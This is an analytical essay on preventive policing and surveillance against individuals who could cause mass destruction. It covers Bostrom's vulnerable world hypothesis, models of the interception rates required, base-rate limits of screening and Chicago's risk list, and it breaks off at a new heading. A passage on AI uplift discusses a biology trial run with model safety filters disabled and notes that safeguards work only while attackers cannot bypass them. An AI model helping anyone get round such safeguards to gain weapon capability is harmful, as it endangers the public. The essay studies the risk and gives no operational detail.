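# Preventive policing and surveillance against individuals who could misuse dangerous technology

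## The problem of individuals who could cause mass destruction

Preventive policing means finding and stopping people before they commit a crime. Police forces and intelligence agencies already do some of this, mostly against terrorists. Since the early 2000s, some scientists, lawyers and philosophers have asked whether states will need far more of it, because a future technology (biology is the usual example) could let one person or a small group kill millions. Arresting the attackers afterwards would be of little use, and stopping them in time would mean watching people closely, including the vast majority who would never attempt an attack.

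The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), illustrates the problem with an invented history called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard got the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb from it turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, since other physicists would have found it too, and nobody could have removed all the glass and metal from the world. In the optimistic version of this history, people destroy many cities and governments respond with informant networks, raids on private homes and on-the-spot executions, while in the pessimistic version law and order break down altogether.

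### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, the hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless humanity has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

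"Devastation" here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which today would be about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double that of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The hypothesis therefore concerns events far larger than any terrorist attack so far, including those of 11 September 2001. Bostrom sets the threshold below human extinction because he wants to know when a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic prevention.

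The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crime virtually impossible. No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, least of all when countries believe their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, while a few, called the "apocalyptic residual", would do things that destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

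Bostrom says the police would have to prevent any action that is "highly illegal". He never defines this formally. He comes closest when describing the default condition, where he singles out acts that more than 99 per cent of the population very strongly reject. Such acts include blowing up a city but not smoking cannabis or joining a banned demonstration, because too many people do these things or sympathise with those who do. His hypothesis therefore supports only a narrow power, as he stresses. But a state might not keep the power narrow, since the cameras used to catch someone assembling a bomb could also catch someone printing leaflets.

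### From the hypothesis to preventive policing

The hypothesis also covers dangers such as nuclear arms races and runaway climate change, where the trouble lies in the incentives of states or of whole populations. Policing matters most for what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. For that case his reasoning comes down to this:

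1. Some technology may make mass destruction cheap and easy.
2. If enough people can get hold of it, a few of them will use it.
3. The threat of punishment will not stop all of those few.
4. Once the knowledge and materials have spread, governments cannot always withdraw them.
5. So only intercepting attackers before they act gives general protection.

Nobody knows whether mass destruction will become easy, and intuition is a poor guide. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, said the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also calculates that a kilotonne of nuclear yield contains about as much energy as $50,000 of wholesale electricity, so energy is not what makes bombs expensive. He sketches a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis" that humanity is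 extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even with policing and government as they are. He thinks many technology enthusiasts take this for granted. Experiments cannot settle the matter in the usual way, because both hypotheses concern every technology that might ever exist. The possibility of easy mass destruction is enough to start the argument for surveillance, but Bostrom accepts that the strength of his case is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

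How easy an attack must be before it threatens civilization depends on how much damage one attack does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could in a year make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years. In the "easy nukes" scenario, no single bomber could bring down civilization, but hundreds of people might each destroy a city without needing to coordinate.

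It seems hard to deny that some people would cause mass destruction if they could. Bostrom appeals to the law of large numbers, arguing that if any randomly chosen person has even a small chance of wanting this kind of destruction, out of ideology, revenge, delusion or just to see what happens, then a large enough population will contain some who do. Partial precedents include the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons and, Bostrom thinks, would likely have used them. The number of such people is far less certain, and how reliable policing would need to be depends heavily on it.

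Bostrom guesses that halving the residual, the group of people willing to cause mass destruction, would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization with a new technology, and he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Suppose 1,000 people are willing and the number needed is between 1 and 1,000. Cutting the willing to 500 helps only if the number needed is above 500, and on a logarithmic scale those values make up log₁₀(2) ÷ 3, or about a tenth, of the range. With a million willing people and a range from one to a million, the benefit falls to about a twentieth.

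In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarianism creates some members of the residual, so it should not be treated as a fixed list of people. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, creeping surveillance could radicalise more people and enlarge the group it is meant to stop. His evidence is a novel and scholarship on totalitarian ideology, with no data on actual attackers, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, his argument is a reason not to assume that the number of attackers stays the same as policing gets harsher.

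Deterrence works by threatening a punishment that outweighs what the criminal expects to gain. A person who expects or wants to die in the attack has little to fear from prison. Punishment also comes too late. A state can survive imperfect deterrence of ordinary murder because each failure kills few people, but a handful of attacks with weapons of mass destruction could destroy the state itself. This is why Bostrom thinks deterrence would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator. He does not call it useless, and his list of likely attackers includes extortionists, who presumably want to survive. Deterrence could considerably reduce the number of attackers without eliminating them.

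Szilard's position shows why withdrawing the knowledge is difficult. To persuade colleagues not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. It also takes only one person to reveal it. If 300 people know it, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

Restricting materials is more promising, at least sometimes. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one. The scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium explains this much better than a lack of know-how does. Nielsen quotes the American weapon designer Ted Taylor, who thought one way of making a crude bomb was so simple that he refused to describe it. So the fourth premise is true of weapons whose ingredients are widely available, but that does not include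 nuclear weapons, which have so far come closest to giving individuals the means of mass destruction.

The conclusion is reached by ruling out alternatives, so it is only as strong as the list of alternatives considered. Bostrom rejects a halt to all technological development as unrealistic and itself catastrophic. Defence is a more serious alternative. Better disease monitoring and air filtration, for instance, might make a biological attack survivable. Bostrom wants governments to speed up such work and agrees that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable, but he argues that protection against some weapons may come long after the weapons themselves, or never. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance and avoid developing the dangerous ones. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who doubts that such a map is possible, but does not show how to make one.

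Bostrom notes that interception also depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, whether anyone can observe the preparations, and whether they look different from things people ought to be free to do. The "only interception" claim is therefore most convincing in the worst case, where the weapon is easy to make, its ingredients are common and there is no defence. In other cases, the claim depends heavily on the word "general", because other measures might deal with most of the threats that actually arise without dealing with every imaginable one.

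### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also does not judge whether more surveillance would be good on balance. He says he will discuss "almost nothing" of its potential downsides because people already know them well, but he does mention a few, including that despots could use it against rebellion and an intolerant majority could use it against anyone who lives differently. A shorter version for a general audience, Bostrom and van der Merwe's *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), likewise offers "no judgment" on whether more surveillance would be good on balance.

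Readers have often taken Bostrom to be recommending mass surveillance. Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, quotes him as saying that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, a report on a TED talk he gave in April 2019. He said the paper observes that a general ability to survive a black ball would require extremely effective preventive policing, supported by mass surveillance.

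Bostrom concludes that his reflections provide a "pro tanto reason" to strengthen surveillance, meaning a reason that counts in favour but that other reasons may outweigh. He ends by telling anyone with influence over policing capacity to consider that "fundamental changes" may be the only general solution. These conclusions lean towards stronger surveillance, but they fall far short of a policy because he deliberately leaves most of the drawbacks out of his analysis.

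### Earlier warnings

This worry predates the hypothesis. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, the astronomer Martin Rees (2003) imagined a doomsday machine with "millions of independent fingers on the button" and warned that a single embittered loner "could be one too many". He also feared mistakes, which screening people's motives would not catch.

In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner treated bioterrorism as one of four neglected risks that deserve a cost-benefit analysis. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, found his analysis thin and unevenly applied. A hostile review in Mises Daily quotes Posner describing civil liberties as a "point of balance between security and liberty" and suggesting that people might have to "learn to live with" comprehensive surveillance.

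In *The Future of Violence* (2015), Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum ask how to govern a world in which "anyone can attack anyone from anywhere". According to the publisher's summary, they conclude that governments will be able to protect their citizens only by increasing surveillance and security.

### Bulk and targeted surveillance

Surveillance can be bulk or targeted. Bulk surveillance collects data on many people without requiring suspicion of each one, as when roadside cameras log the number plate of every passing car. Targeted surveillance monitors particular people, places or purchases for a stated reason. A pharmacist does a mild form of it when she checks a customer's identity and records the sale of a cold medicine that can be used to make methamphetamine.

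The most extreme scenario Bostrom describes is a "High-tech Panopticon", a form of bulk surveillance in which everyone wears a camera. But he also suggests background checks for staff in some biology laboratories, better tracking of key materials, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. In a footnote, he describes a partial Panopticon in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the cameras.

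Whether targeted surveillance would be enough depends on what the weapon requires. It needs something fairly scarce to watch, such as a rare ingredient, a special machine or a small group of people with the right training. Bostrom thinks a dangerous new biotechnology might go through a period of several years when only specialists in one type of laboratory could use it, and screening them more closely would significantly reduce the risk. If amateurs could then use the technique with ordinary supplies, watching the relevant people and purchases would eventually mean watching almost everybody. Nuclear weapons have never become that easy to make. Biological weapons are harder to assess. Parson noted in 2007 that the general skills for genetic manipulation were already widespread, but that making an effective weapon might still be very difficult.

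## How reliable prevention would have to be

How well the police would have to perform depends on how many attacks they would face. A short formula relates the two. Let N be the number of people able to carry out a devastating attack, p the share of them who are willing, and r the number of attempts each willing person makes per year. Let q be the interception rate, the share of serious attempts that the police or anyone else stops before they do harm. Then:

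Expected successes per year = N × p × r × (1 − q)

If attempts are independent of each other and none of these numbers changes, successes follow a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare, unconnected events. The chance of no success in T years is then:

exp(−N × p × r × (1 − q) × T)

A serious attempt here means one that would have worked if nobody had intervened, so someone who tries and fails through incompetence does not count as able to make one.

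In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos built almost the same model while trying to explain why astronomers have found no other civilizations. His E is the number of people, groups or states that control some means of ending civilization, and his P is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year. The chance that civilization lasts y years is C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey). When P is small, this is about exp(−EPy), so E × P corresponds to N × p × r with no interception. Median survival is about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years.

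Sotos includes no separate term for policing, but he says nobody knows whether anything short of "pervasive and perfect surveillance" could reduce P to zero. P also covers accidents and foolish acts, which police looking for plotters would mostly miss.

### When everyone is able and when few people are

Suppose that all 8 billion people on Earth could carry out the attack, that one in a million is willing, and that each willing person tries once in 40 years, or roughly once in an adult life. That makes 8,000 willing people, 200 attempts a year and 20,000 attempts a century. To keep the risk of any success in a century below 10 per cent, the expected number of successes must stay below −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. Dividing that by 20,000 gives the largest share of attempts the police can miss, about one in 190,000, so the interception rate q must exceed about 99.9995 per cent. A rate of 99 per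 cent, which would be a very good result against any ordinary crime, would let through two attacks a year.

The requirement applies to the world as a whole. Bostrom argues that if one malicious release could kill billions, not even one state could acceptably leave its citizens unmonitored, including a well-run state that refuses because it values privacy. The arithmetic supports this. Even if the police caught every plotter they watched, leaving more than about 42,000 people unwatched would raise the risk above 10 per cent, and that assumes no plotter deliberately moves to the unwatched place.

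If only 100,000 people were able to carry out an attack, with the same willingness and rate of attempts, the expected number of attempts would fall to 0.25 a century. The chance of an attack in a century would then be about 22 per cent without policing, and intercepting 58 per cent of attempts would reduce it to 10 per cent. If fewer than about 42,000 people were able, meeting that 10 per cent target would require no interception.

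The table gives the interception rate needed to keep the risk of devastation in a century below 10 per cent, assuming one attempt per willing person every 40 years.

| People able | Share willing | Successes needed to devastate civilization | Attempts per century | Interception rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 in a million | 1 | 20,000 | 99.9995% |
| 8 billion | 1 in a million | 10 | 20,000 | 99.97% |
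| 8 billion | 1 in a million | 100 | 20,000 | 99.6% |
| 8 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 | 20 | 99.5% |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 2.5 | 96% |
| 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 | 0.25 | 58% |

Because N and (1 − q) are multiplied, cutting the number of able people tenfold helps exactly as much as cutting the police's misses tenfold. Going from 8 billion able people to 100,000 reduces the number of attempts by a factor of 80,000. To match that, policing would have to miss only one attempt in 80,000, and a system that sensitive would also raise many false alarms. This is the main argument for controlling scarce materials, equipment and training wherever a weapon depends on them. If a weapon needs only common ingredients and public knowledge, nobody can reduce N, and prevention depends entirely on q.

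The 100,000 case assumes, however, that able people are no more likely to be willing than anyone else. That assumption fails if people can acquire the ability in order to attack. If 1 per cent of the world's 8,000 willing people went through the necessary training, the pool of 100,000 would contain 80 willing people instead of the expected 0.1. There would be two attempts a year, and the required interception rate would rise from 58 per cent to about 99.95 per cent. In an extreme example from Sotos, a single person acquires the skills specifically to end civilization and is certain to use them. The expected survival time then drops to zero, however peaceful everyone else is.

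Besides making the training long and difficult, somebody has to screen the people who enter it. The United States does this to some extent. Institutions that handle dangerous pathogens have to assess whether staff with access are suitable, and federal agencies vet those staff too. Bostrom notes that such schemes lack global coordination, so a bad actor could look for a country with laxer rules, and that they focus on samples of organisms when information and technology increasingly matter more.

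### If civilization can survive several attacks

The required rate also falls if civilization can survive one successful attack. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, it takes attacks on hundreds of cities to bring civilization down. If the threshold were 100 successes in a century, q would need to be about 99.6 per cent instead of 99.9995, which is a much weaker requirement. Measures that make each attack less deadly would weaken it further. But at 99.6 per cent, with 200 attempts a year, the world would still lose a city in most years.

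An earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos set out to generalise, shows that survival can be a misleading measure. Cooper imagined 10 billion people, growing by 2 per cent a year, each with a one-in-10-million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. On average, it took 8,000 years for the population to fall below 4,000, which Cooper defined as extinction. But on those figures there would be about 1,000 attacks in the first year. The population would collapse almost immediately, and the survivors would last so long mainly because so few were left to attack each other.

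Attempts are also less likely to be independent after a first attack. Bostrom expects the idea of using such a weapon to become far more prominent once someone has used it, so one success could raise p. A method that evades the police once may also work for the next person who copies it, so police failures could come in clusters. However, a first attack would also frighten governments into much heavier policing. The formula leaves out these effects, so its results for many attacks over a century are rougher than its results for the first one.

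### How many people are willing

Bostrom assumes, without deriving the figure from data, that one person in a million would not be deterred by any punishment. He thinks the true share could well be higher. The few real cases that resemble what he has in mind are hard to count.

Aum Shinrikyo came closest to being both willing and able, but under the definition used here it was only willing. The cult had money, trained scientists and a leader who preached the end of the world. Its attempts at biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone, and the nerve gas it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it could have killed. Aum also shows that attackers sometimes act in groups, although p refers to individuals, and that a group can recruit people with skills its leader lacks.

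The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that one man had sent them, an Army biodefence researcher named Bruce Ivins, who killed himself before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, a lone actor had both specialist skill and the willingness to kill with it. It is much less clear that he wanted to cause mass death, because some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin.

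Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", was a former mathematics professor who wanted industrial society to collapse. Between 1978 and 1995 his bombs killed three people and injured 23. One went off in the hold of an airliner but failed to bring it down. His training in pure mathematics did not help him much in building weapons. He is perhaps the best example of an intelligent person who might have used a far worse weapon had one been available, though nobody can know whether he would have.

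These cases give some support to the objection that few people want mass death and that one person rarely has both the skill and the intent to cause it. A smaller attack is usually enough for someone who wants a political concession, and that person may give up if offered something else. Fewer people want destruction for its own sake, and many of them may be incapable of years of patient technical work. If people with the skill are less likely to have the intent, multiplying N by p overstates the number who have both.

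The historical record is too sparse to show how many people would be willing to mount a devastating attack. Suppose that all of the roughly 180,000 people whom Sotos counts as experienced authors on genetic techniques had been able to mount one for the past 25 years. If one in a million were willing, and each willing person made one attempt per 40 years, the chance of seeing any attempt in that period would be about 10 per cent. The absence of attempts is therefore what one would expect, but it would also be expected if only one in a billion were willing. If the anthrax letters count as an attempt, which is debatable, the observed rate is about nine times the assumed one, so whether the assumption looks too high or too low depends on how this one case is classified.

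If everyone were able to cause a catastrophe, the number of people willing to do so would make little difference to how reliable prevention had to be. Even if only one person in a billion were willing, there would be eight such people in the world and 20 attempts a century, and the police would still have to stop 99.5 per cent of those attempts. Bostrom makes a similar point about efforts to reduce the number of extremists, estimating that halving the number of willing people would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk.

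Bostrom's reply has two limits. First, it depends on a large pool of people able to carry out an attack. In the 100,000 case with no policing, halving p cuts the risk over a century from 22 per cent to about 12. Second, it applies equally to policing. Halving the share of attackers who get through has the same effect as halving the number who try, so by his reasoning a moderate improvement in policing would also remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk. His argument supports only policing that cuts the number of successful attacks by several orders of magnitude.

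Improving q may also raise p. If Ćirković is right that oppressive states create some of the people who want to destroy everything, then a programme that raised interception from 90 to 95 per cent but doubled the number of willing attackers would leave the expected number of successful attacks unchanged.

### How many people are able

Sotos puts N at about two today for weapons that could end civilization, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate how large N could become, he imagined that someone discovers a civilization-ending genetic technique and asked how many people could use it. As a stand-in, he counted the people who published scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.56 million names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. He accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms.

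If one person in a million were willing, and each willing person made one attempt every 40 years, civilization's median survival time would be about 150 years with the smaller group and about 18 years with the larger. Growth in the number of able people would shorten these times. In Sotos's model, growth of 1 per cent a year reduces a median of 600 years to about 190.

AI could raise N by helping people do things they aren't trained to do. The best direct evidence on biology is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All participants had the internet, and half also had the leading models of summer 2025, with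 the filters for dangerous content switched off.

AI did not significantly change how many people completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. However, people with AI tended to get further. The researchers tracked 22 steps, and people with AI reached 21 of them more often than people without it. Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

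So few people completed the tasks that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and nobody had to join the tasks into one continuous process, so completing them falls far short of being able to make a weapon. Still, even if AI had multiplied N by 2.6, the top of the range, that would be a small change next to the 80,000-fold gap between the two worked cases. The more serious reservation is that the models are now well over a year old, and the researchers warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case at the frontier.

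Nobody has published a comparable trial of the models of late 2026, so the evidence on them comes mostly from the companies that make them. The AI company Anthropic assesses its strongest models separately for existing weapons and for novel chemical or biological weapons. When it released Claude Mythos 5 earlier in the year, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the threshold for known weapons but not for novel ones. It called the second judgement "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reached the same two conclusions, again with some uncertainty about novel weapons.

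In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. One reason to worry about the tests is that the newest automated one for novel weapons dated from May, three months before Mythos 5.1 came out, according to an outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*.

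AI help with known weapons raises the number of people who can do something already possible, which may fall well short of devastating civilization. AI help with novel weapons could produce the kind of technology that the vulnerable world hypothesis is about. But the threshold for novel weapons is whether AI could replace rare expertise for a well-resourced team, so an AI model could cross it even if lone amateurs still couldn't use the resulting technology.

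A model can also have capabilities that the public cannot use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5 and has since loosened the restriction. These restrictions are an attempt to hold down N, and they can work only while attackers cannot bypass them or get equivalent help from another company's model.

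Cyberattacks do not require a laboratory, so attackers do not face the practical obstacles that held back the novices in the biology trial. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did far better than its Claude Opus 4.8, but only modestly better than Claude Mythos Preview, on tests of skills such as writing code that exploits software flaws.

Breaking into computers is very different from killing millions of people, so these scores are weak evidence about N for weapons of mass destruction. But if a new model put such a weapon within reach of amateurs, N could grow from thousands to millions long before any state could build a police force able to stop nearly every attempt.

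## Finding a few plotters among millions of people

Sometimes an informant or a worried relative tells the police about a plotter. When nobody does, the police can try prediction, which means searching records on a large population for people who look likely to attack.

An agency starts by collecting data, such as records of arrests, purchases, journeys or social media posts. A formula or a trained model turns each person's data into a score. The agency then chooses a threshold and flags everyone who scores above it. Finally, somebody reviews each flagged case and decides whether to drop it, investigate further or send an officer.

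Bad data can ruin a search for plotters from the start. In September 2026, police in Lexington, Kentucky, arrived at an innocent couple's home in the middle of the night with guns drawn because a camera had misidentified their truck. The Institute for Justice (2026), a public interest law firm, keeps a log of such errors. But even with perfect data, a system would flag some innocent people who behave like plotters and miss some plotters who behave like everybody else.

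### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a country has 60 million adults, 60 of whom are plotting an attack, so the base rate is one in a million. A computer screens everyone. It catches 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of other people:

Plotters flagged = 60 × 0.99 ≈ 59

Innocent people flagged = 59,999,940 × 0.001 ≈ 60,000

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged person is a plotter:

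P(plotter | flagged) = (0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

A person flagged by the screen has a one in a thousand chance of being a plotter, up from one in a million. That is an excellent result for a test, but 999 out of 1,000 alarms are still false.

Suppose that detectives then review every flagged person, using a method that recognises 95 per cent of plotters and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of innocent people. If the errors in the review are independent of those in the screen, about 56 plotters and 600 innocent people remain. Each remaining suspect has roughly a 9 per cent chance of being a plotter, and a national police force could investigate 656 people thoroughly. However, the two stages together miss about four plotters. Even if the police stop every plotter they identify, they can intercept at most 94 per cent, far below the 99.9995 per cent needed if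 everybody were able to mount a devastating attack.

Real tests are seldom independent. Someone writing a thriller about a bombing may search for explosives, order books about them and visit possible targets, and the same behaviour that triggers a false alarm in the screen is likely to mislead the reviewer too. Both stages may draw on the same records, and a reviewer who knows that a computer has flagged someone may start out suspicious. If the review wrongly confirmed 20 per cent of the innocent people instead of 1 per cent, it would leave 12,000 false alarms, and only about one remaining suspect in 200 would be a plotter.

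The example also assumes a high base rate. If the 60 people were willing to attack but each tried only once in 40 years, the country would have only one or two active plotters in a given year, and the screen would raise about 40,000 false alarms for each.

### Choosing a threshold

A lower threshold catches more plotters and flags more innocent people. To see how steep the trade-off can be, suppose that the scores of plotters and of innocent people each follow a bell curve of the same width, spaced to give the 99 and 0.1 per cent above. Moving the threshold would have these effects:

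| Share of plotters caught | Plotters missed, out of 60 | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 95.5% | 2.7 | 6,000 |
| 99% | 0.6 | 60,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 600,000 |
| 99.9995% | 0.0003 | 9.5 million |

To reach 99.9995 per cent, the agency would have to flag about one adult in six. Only a better test, with the two curves further apart, can reduce both kinds of error at once.

The right threshold for acting against someone depends on how bad each mistake is. If F is the harm of acting against an innocent person and M is the harm of missing a plotter, acting does less expected harm than waiting when the probability that the person is a plotter exceeds F ÷ (F + M). *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) cites a study that looked for problem police officers with a threshold of 50 per cent, which gives equal weight to missing a bad officer and flagging a good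 one.

Bostrom considers a much lower threshold, suggesting that frightened states might jail anybody who, according to "unreliable indicators", has a more than 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. At that threshold, missing an attacker counts as 99 times as bad as jailing an innocent person. He also thinks that after the ruin of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, which is almost the same ratio. He is predicting what people would accept in an emergency and does not recommend either policy.

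Under the 1 per cent rule in the worked example, authorities would jail nobody based on the screen alone. After an independent review, they would jail all 656 remaining suspects, or about 11 innocent people per plotter. If those numbers were reliable and each plotter really could destroy a city, the case for detaining them all would be hard to dismiss, since 56 ruined cities are much worse than 600 wrongful imprisonments.

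But the same reasoning could justify imprisoning people at random. If an attack would kill a million people, and a wrongful life sentence is as bad as one death, the break-even threshold for imprisoning someone is about a one-in-a-million chance that they are a plotter. That is the base rate, so a person picked at random would meet it. Either expected deaths are not all that matters, or the response has to be much milder than prison. Bostrom mentions in a note that people under weak suspicion could instead be barred from the equipment and materials they would need. A false alarm would then do much less harm, which makes a low threshold easier to defend.

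Any such rule also requires somebody to know that a suspect's probability is 1 per cent and not 0.01 per cent.

### Too few attacks to learn from

In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper (2006) argue that nobody could build a good enough test for terrorism. Jonas was a scientist at IBM, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They point out that a retailer can learn from millions of past purchases, and a bank from thousands of known frauds a year, but there are only one or two major terrorist incidents every few years, each planned and carried out differently. Even in marketing, with all its data, more than 90 per cent of the people companies target buy nothing. A mistaken terrorism investigation is far more harmful than a wasted advertisement, which costs the company perhaps a dollar.

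Without a pattern to look for, an agency might flag anything unusual, as the police system in China's Xinjiang region partly does. Jonas and Harper object that everyone is unusual in some way and that terrorists could escape notice by acting as normally as possible.

They would rather start from a known suspect and follow the links to other people. Two of the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were already suspects, one had his name and address in the San Diego phone book, and members of the group shared homes, phone numbers and a credit card. This approach can work so well because of base rates. If one in 1,000 of a known terrorist's contacts were a plotter, about half the contacts flagged by the screen described above would be plotters, compared with one in 1,000 of those flagged when screening the whole population. Following links would not find a lone actor with no link to any suspect.

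Jonas and Harper also describe a real attempt at prediction by Hank Asher, the owner of a data company called Seisint. Days after the September 11 attacks, he searched its records for people with traits that he thought might suggest terrorist ties, including ethnicity and religion. He got 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. Jonas and Harper stress that more than 99 per cent of the names were wrong even though Asher already knew who had attacked and how. Their criticism is fair, but hijackers were tens of thousands of times more common on his list than in the population, and the FBI could have looked into 1,200 people. Hindsight is the more serious problem, because nobody knows how many equally plausible lists he might have drawn up on 10 September, or whether any would have contained a hijacker.

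A shortage of known plotters also makes it hard to check how well a test works. To be 95 per cent confident that the test misses fewer than 1 per cent of plotters, an agency would have to try it on about 300 known plotters without a miss. For attacks that could kill millions, there may be no known plotters.

Taipale (2007) replied to Jonas and Harper in testimony to the US Senate a month later. He argued that counterterrorism needs predictive tools, and that features such as tamper-proof audit logs could make them subject to familiar forms of oversight. Better oversight would not supply the missing cases, but an agency can do without them if the weapon requires something scarce that the agency can watch for. Jonas and Harper's argument is stronger for weapons with common ingredients, where the agency has to guess people's intentions from ordinary behaviour.

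### Chicago's list of people at risk

Gun violence is a fairer test of prediction than terrorism because a large city has hundreds of past cases to learn from. In 2013 Chicago's police began a pilot of the Strategic Subject List, meant to identify people at high risk of killing or being killed. The Illinois Institute of Technology built the first version of the model using records of people arrested together. For each person, it counted how many of their fellow arrestees had later become homicide victims, and how many victims had been arrested with those fellow arrestees. Police staff adjusted the results using their own intelligence, and local commanders received a list of 426 names.

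Saunders and colleagues evaluated the pilot. The police refused to choose names at random, but they had left some high-scoring people off the list, which made a comparison possible. The researchers took 17,754 unlisted people with at least one link to a homicide victim and weighted them to resemble the listed group in age, arrest record and other respects. They then adjusted for the remaining differences in risk score.

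Over the following year Chicago had 405 homicide victims, and only three of them were on the list. People on the list were in unusual danger, as about 0.7 per cent of them became homicide victims, compared with 0.003 per cent of residents without a criminal record. But the rate was about 0.36 per cent among unlisted people with a link to a victim, so the list was only about twice as good at identifying future victims as checking for a link.

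Being on the list had no measurable effect on a person's chance of becoming a victim, and the programme had no measurable effect on the city's homicide trend. Listed people had more contact with the police and were 2.88 times as likely as similar unlisted people to be arrested for a shooting, though that estimate is shaky because it compares nine people with five. The police told the researchers that they had looked through the list for suspects after shootings, so the list may have helped them solve crimes without preventing any.

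The trial is better evidence against the programme than against prediction itself, because commanders got almost no guidance on what to do with the names. Most just told officers to contact the people listed. In more than two thirds of the management presentations the researchers observed, nobody mentioned the list.

According to Fox News, the police complained that the study covered their earliest model and did not evaluate the predictions. Saunders and colleagues accept both points. They also report the developers' claim that 29 per cent of the top 400 people in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a large improvement, but most of those 400 people would still be false alarms, and some of those involved in gun violence would be victims rather than perpetrators.

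In May 2016 the department said that three out of four shooting victims that year had been on the list. Chicago magazine noted that nobody could independently verify the list's accuracy. The claim may also mean little. By 2018 nearly 400,000 people had a score, because the system scored everyone arrested in the previous four years. In the pilot year, 79 per cent of homicide victims already had a criminal history. If "on the list" meant having any score, the police could have included about as many of the victims by listing everyone with a criminal record.

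The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) concluded that the risk scores were unreliable. Nobody updated them between August 2016 and January 2019, and neither the police nor their outside evaluator tested versions two to five of the model. Human review was also a weak safeguard. One district commander believed that about 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but police data identified only 16 per cent as confirmed members. The department ended the programme in November 2019.

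### Israel's search for lone attackers

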